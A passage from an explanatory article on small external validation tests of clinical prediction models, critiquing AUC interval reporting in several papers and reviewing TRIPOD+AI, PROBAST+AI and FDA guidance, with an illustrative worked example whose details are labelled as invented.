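**Hearing loss.** *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model* makes a milder claim, that the model keeps "good predictive stability and generalization performance", and says readers should bear in mind the modest sample size. It gives the sensitivity first as 37 of 50 and then as 37 of 45, so the number of people with hearing loss could be 50 or 45. The recomputed interval is the same with either number, and it supports a claim that the model ranks patients usefully at that hospital.

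But the external patients may not have provided an independent test. The researchers ranked many machine-learning methods "after incorporating external validation" and highlighted the one with the highest AUC across the validation sets. If they used that ranking to choose the model, its external AUC is probably somewhat too high, because the highest of many AUCs tends to be high partly by chance.

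**Drain after a brain haemorrhage.** The fourth paper, by Zheng and colleagues, made the claim of robust generalizability mentioned earlier. Its published interval is 0.13 wide, but the shortcut gives a width of 0.19 for 24 events and 78 non-events. A width of 0.13 would normally require about twice as many patients. The DeLong method could give a narrower interval than the shortcut if the 24 patients with the outcome all had similar scores, but a gap this large is a reason to check the calculation.

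Zheng and colleagues also interpret a p-value of 0.263 for the fall in AUC from 0.894 to 0.867 as evidence of "satisfactory cross-center stability". That p-value doesn't fit their confidence interval, which implies a standard error of 0.033 for the external AUC alone, so a two-sided test of a 0.027 fall would give a p-value of at least 0.42. The test may have been one-sided, but either way the result doesn't establish stability.

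One paper reports that the share of patients who needed a drain rose from 5.3% in the low-risk group to 35.7% in the intermediate group and 64.7% in the high-risk group. With 24 events among 102 patients, the counts must be 3 of 57, 10 of 28 and 11 of 17. The 95% confidence interval for the high-risk group runs from about 41% to 83%. The model clearly separates low-risk patients from the rest, but the risk in the high-risk group is very uncertain.

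*Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* evaluates, on 174 patients, a model that predicts how much of a brain tumour surgeons will remove. It reports an overall AUC of 0.78 as "confirming consistent classification performance" across the three categories. The AUCs for the individual categories were 0.75, 0.69 and 0.59. Even with 174 patients in total, the confidence interval for the lowest started at 0.50, the value for guessing.

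The overall AUC is higher than the AUCs for all three categories. This can happen when researchers pool the categories, because the pooled AUC also rises when the model gives higher scores to common categories. The interval for the category with an AUC of 0.69 runs from 0.53 to 0.85, about the width that the shortcut gives for 14 patients in the smaller group.

### A claim that fits its data

*Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Model to Predict Brain Injury* has the smallest of the five tests and the most careful wording. Its model had an AUC of 0.897 (interval 0.672 to 1.000) on 35 preterm infants from a later period. As in the kidney study, this was higher than the internal result, but the researchers write that the estimates "should not be overinterpreted" and that the apparent improvement probably reflects small-sample variation rather than stronger generalizability.

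The paper also reports that the model underestimated how often brain injury occurred, and it calls for recalibration and a larger external test. The published interval is wider than the recomputed one, which suggests that one of the two groups had far fewer than 17 infants. The paper gives readers an accurate idea of how little 35 patients can establish.

The researchers in the running example could likewise report that the AUC at the second hospital was 0.85, based on 20 events, with a logit interval from 0.70 to 0.93, and that the test was too small to show whether performance had fallen from 0.88. They would then have to drop the claim that the model generalises.

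## What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

If the researchers in the running example followed the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, they could still claim that their model generalises, but they would publish nearly everything a reader needs to see that the claim is too strong.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reporting checklist that replaces the 2015 version of TRIPOD. It covers studies that develop or test a prediction model with regression or machine learning. It lists what a paper should contain, and its developers state that it is not a tool for judging quality.

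Reviewers use a risk-of-bias tool to judge a study. The current one for prediction models is PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the 2019 PROBAST. Regulators decide whether a company may sell a product. Good reporting doesn't make a weak study strong, and even a well-reported, unbiased study can still be too small for a regulator to rely on.

Several other reporting checklists cover related kinds of study. STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI-based tests, CLAIM (updated in 2024) is for medical imaging studies that use AI, and TRIPOD-Cluster (2023) is for prediction models studied in clustered data, such as patients from several hospitals. A paper on a model that diagnoses cancer from scans at five hospitals might need more than one of these.

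*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) identified 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting clinical AI, most of them reporting guidelines. Only 11.4% included validation matched to the model's intended use, and only 15.9% covered clinical indicators such as predictive values or calibration.

### The items that matter for a small external test

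The table compares TRIPOD+AI with the part of PROBAST+AI that covers testing a model. The numbers are TRIPOD+AI item numbers and PROBAST+AI question numbers.

| Subject | What TRIPOD+AI users report | What PROBAST+AI users judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | How they arrived at the study size and why it was sufficient to answer the research question (10) | Whether there is evidence that the size was reasonable (4.2) |
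| Patients and events | Patients with and without the outcome, and the numbers in each analysis (20a, 21) | No separate question |
| Uncertainty | Performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups (23a) | No separate question |
| Calibration | All performance measures used and the reasons for them, with calibration as an example (12e) | Whether the measures were appropriate, with calibration, discrimination and net benefit as examples (4.7) |
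| Results by site | Whether and how they quantified variation between sites (12d), and the results if they examined it (23b) | No separate question |
| Similarity of patients | Differences between the development and test data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors (16, 20c) | Whether the patients are representative (1.3) and match the assessor's intended use |
| Limitations | The effect of problems such as a small sample on uncertainty and generalisability (26) | No separate question |

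Neither column contains a minimum number of events or a maximum interval width. Both documents include a glossary, but neither defines "generalises" or "generalisability". TRIPOD+AI uses "evaluation" instead of "validation", partly because its developers agree with Van Calster and colleagues that no model is ever truly validated.

Item 10 comes closest to a rule about sample size, but how strict it is depends on the research question. A sample of 100 patients is enough to test whether the model ranks patients better than chance at the second hospital, since an AUC of 0.85 with 20 events is far from 0.5, but it is far too small to test whether performance held up. Researchers can justify their sample size with the first question and then draw a conclusion about the second.

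They can also justify a small sample by choosing favourable assumptions. In the running example, an AUC interval 0.1 wide requires about 600 patients if the researchers expect a true AUC of 0.80, but only about 340 if they expect 0.90. Riley and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with AUCs 0.05 above and below the expected one, which would expose a favourable choice. A reviewer can check the assumptions only if the paper reports them, so the request for "details of any sample size calculation" may be the most useful part of item 10.

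The items on variation between sites have a gap too. Item 23b applies only if the researchers examined the variation. None of the clustered oncology studies that Whittle and colleagues reviewed looked for differences between sites, so none would have had anything to report under it. Item 12d is stricter, because researchers should describe "if and how" they handled the variation, and a team that ignored it should presumably say so. But a team that tests its model at one outside hospital has no variation between sites to describe. The item is therefore least useful for papers like the one in the running example, even though their readers know the least about how the AUC varies.

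It is sensible to ask for confidence intervals for subgroups, but a small test set can't provide useful ones. If half of the 100 external patients were women, there would be about 10 events for each sex. At an AUC of 0.85, each interval would be about 0.31 wide, so the study would probably miss even a large difference between men and women. The two intervals are still worth publishing, because readers can then see that the study didn't settle whether performance differs by sex.

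TRIPOD+AI also has a separate 13-item checklist for abstracts, which includes the number of patients, the number of events and performance estimates with confidence intervals. Following it would correct the lack of confidence intervals that Andaur Navarro and colleagues found in most abstracts. However, it has an item for overall interpretation but none for limitations, so researchers could describe the small sample in the discussion, as item 26 of the main checklist requires, and still claim in the abstract that the model generalises.

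### Is a small test a biased one?

Reviewers who use PROBAST+AI to assess how a model was tested answer 18 questions in four groups: patients and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The answers range from "yes" to "no", with an option to record that the paper gives no information. Reviewers then rate the risk of bias in each group and overall as low, high or unclear. A "no" is a warning but doesn't automatically lead to a high-risk rating.

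In this tool, bias means systematic error in the estimated performance. Moons and colleagues warn readers not to confuse it with imprecision, which they define as the wide confidence intervals that come from a small test sample. Yet this bias-rating tool includes a question about whether the sample size was reasonable.

This may look inconsistent, because a small random sample doesn't by itself make an AUC too high or too low on average. For the running example, one reviewer could answer "no" to the question about size and still reasonably rate the risk of bias as low, while another could rate it as high. This kind of choice may explain some of the disagreement between the teams led by Groot and Smiley, who used the older PROBAST.

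But imprecision turns into bias when people select which results to publish. Suppose a model's true AUC at outside hospitals is always 0.80, and many teams each test it on 20 events and 80 non-events. If only the teams that observe at least 0.80 publish, the average published AUC will be about 0.85. With 200 events and 800 non-events per test, the same selection would give an average of only 0.82. Reviewers usually can't see the unpublished tests, so they have good reason to be more suspicious of a small published test than its interval alone would justify.

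PROBAST+AI users also rate applicability, meaning how well the patients, predictors and outcome match their own purpose. A doctor at a third hospital could rate the running example as low risk of bias and still have serious concerns about applicability, for example because the second hospital's patients were much younger. This rating is more useful than a general verdict that a model "generalises" because it concerns one particular place. It doesn't estimate how far the AUC might differ there, which requires a prediction interval.

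A study can get a good rating without an external test. If researchers developed a model on a large dataset and validated it internally, reviewers may lower the overall risk of bias from high to low, provided the other three groups of questions raise no concerns. Van Calster and colleagues likewise argue that journals shouldn't require external validation in every paper on a new model. A good internal validation may well be more informative than an external test with 20 events, although it can't reveal problems that arise only at other hospitals.

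### The US Food and Drug Administration

André and colleagues, citing a 2024 document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), write that the agency requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI-enabled devices for approval. Such a requirement would carry more force than a journal's checklist, because a company that can't satisfy the FDA can't sell its device in the United States. However, requiring an interval doesn't limit how wide it may be.

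The FDA has drafted more specific advice in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025. The draft covers what companies should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. Its cover labels the recommendations nonbinding and marks the draft "Not for Implementation".

According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, two device-industry associations objected that the draft concentrated on complex AI devices and neglected simpler ones. They wanted advice tailored to different types of device instead of a "one-size-fits-all" approach.

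In October 2026 the document was still a draft. The FDA had put it on the lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, to be published if resources allowed. The agency then moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). That would mean a final version by the end of September 2027, but the date isn't guaranteed, since one of the new priorities was left over from the year before.

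In August 2025 the FDA also published final, nonbinding recommendations on plans that let a company change an AI-enabled device without a new application for each change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. These plans include performance requirements for the changes. A company that tests an updated model on a few dozen patients will have the same difficulty as the researchers in the running example, because the test could easily miss a real fall in performance.

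Regulators can set a performance goal, which is a minimum value that the lower limit of a device's confidence interval must exceed, so a wide interval can cause a device to fail. In the running example the logit interval is 0.70 to 0.93, so the model would fail a goal of 0.75 even though its observed AUC is 0.85. With the same AUC but 200 events and 800 non-events, the interval would be 0.81 to 0.88 and the model would pass.

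A larger test set therefore makes a performance goal easier to meet, but it makes it harder to satisfy the informal rule that a model is validated if the external interval includes the internal AUC. If the true AUC is 0.85, a company would need about 375 patients, 75 of them with the outcome, for an 80% chance of meeting a goal of 0.75. For a goal of 0.80, it would need about 1,250 patients, 250 of them with the outcome. Meeting the goal at one hospital shows adequate performance only at that hospital.

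### The running example as a compliant paragraph

The researchers in the running example could report their external test as follows. The AUC intervals use the Hanley-McNeil shortcut on the logit scale, and the patient and calibration details are invented.

> The model's equation was not changed for the external test. The second hospital admitted 112 eligible patients in 2025, and the test set excluded 12 who lacked a blood result that the model needs. Of the remaining 100, 20 had the outcome. They were older than the internal test patients (median age 71 against 66), but the outcome rate was 20% at both hospitals. The sample size was not calculated in advance because the hospital had no more eligible patients. A confidence interval for the AUC 0.1 wide would have required about 480. The AUC was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.93), against 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91) in the internal test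 set, a fall of 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.18). It was 0.87 (0.67 to 0.96) in women, with 12 events among 55 patients, and 0.82 (0.56 to 0.94) in men, with 8 events among 45. The model predicted 18 events and 20 occurred, an observed/expected ratio of 1.11 (0.75 to 1.64). The calibration slope was 0.90 (0.43 to 1.37). The model ranked patients better than chance at this hospital, but the test was too small to show whether it performs as well there as at the first hospital. One external hospital also cannot show how much the model's performance varies between hospitals.

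This covers the items in the table on size, events, uncertainty, calibration, case mix and limitations. A complete paper would also need the rest of the checklist, such as eligibility criteria, funding and code availability.

Better reporting gives readers more information, but the study still has far too few patients. A strict reviewer might object that the paragraph fails item 10, because in it the researchers admit that the sample was too small instead of justifying its size. They could easily satisfy that reviewer by writing that they aimed for an AUC interval no more than 0.25 wide, which 100 patients provide, but the paper would then be less informative.

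With the same results, the researchers could instead make the much bolder claim that the model "generalises well to an external population", mention the small sample among the limitations, and still satisfy every TRIPOD+AI item. A reviewer would have to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers. Andaur Navarro and colleagues made the SPIN-PM framework for this problem, which TRIPOD+AI was not designed to address.

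*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduces a system for scoring how completely papers follow the checklist, so that researchers can compare fields. These scores have the same limit, since a field could raise its score considerably without testing more patients.

### A fixed minimum or case-by-case judgement

TRIPOD+AI deliberately does not prescribe how researchers should test a model. Its content came from a consensus process that started with 65 candidate items and included two rounds of expert surveys and a final meeting with 28 participants. A panel like this can agree fairly easily that a paper should state its number of events, but would find it harder to agree on one number that suits every disease and model.

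The best argument for judgement is that the number of cases needed varies so much. André and colleagues found that reliable confidence intervals took anywhere from a few dozen cases to several thousand, depending on the task and the performance measure. A fixed rule can therefore set the sample size far too low or far too high. Riley and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that calls for at least 200 events and 200 non-events to draw a calibration curve. For their covid-19 model, 200 events correspond to about 465 patients, roughly half the 949 given by the tailored calculation. In another setting, researchers following the same rule could collect far more data than they need, at considerable cost.

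A fixed minimum could also block useful studies. A hospital may take many years to collect 100 events for a rare disease, but 20 events are still worth publishing because others can pool them. A minimum of 100 events per hospital would exclude ten hospitals with 20 events each, even though their combined 200 events would be more informative than 200 from one hospital.

The argument for a fixed rule is that researchers have not used their own judgement well. Almost none of the oncology studies that Whittle and colleagues reviewed reported a sample-size calculation. Researchers who set their own target can also do so after they know how many patients they have. A reviewer without statistical training can check in a few seconds whether a test set has 100 events, but can't easily tell whether a target confidence interval width of 0.25 is reasonable.

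Most of the objections to a fixed minimum apply to rules about which studies researchers may publish. A journal could instead restrict what researchers may claim. They could publish a test of any size with its intervals, but the model would have to pass a non-inferiority test, with a margin fixed in advance, before they could write that performance held up. The running example would fail such a test with a margin of 0.05. To write that a model generalises, they would also need data from several external hospitals and a prediction interval.

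Someone would still have to use judgement to choose the margin and decide how many hospitals count as several. Researchers could also easily evade the rule by using a vaguer word, such as "robust". But the rule would still allow small studies to be published, and others could criticise the choice of margin before anyone saw the results. Journals could adopt it without waiting for a new guideline, since Collins and colleagues already encourage editors to enforce TRIPOD+AI during submission and peer review.
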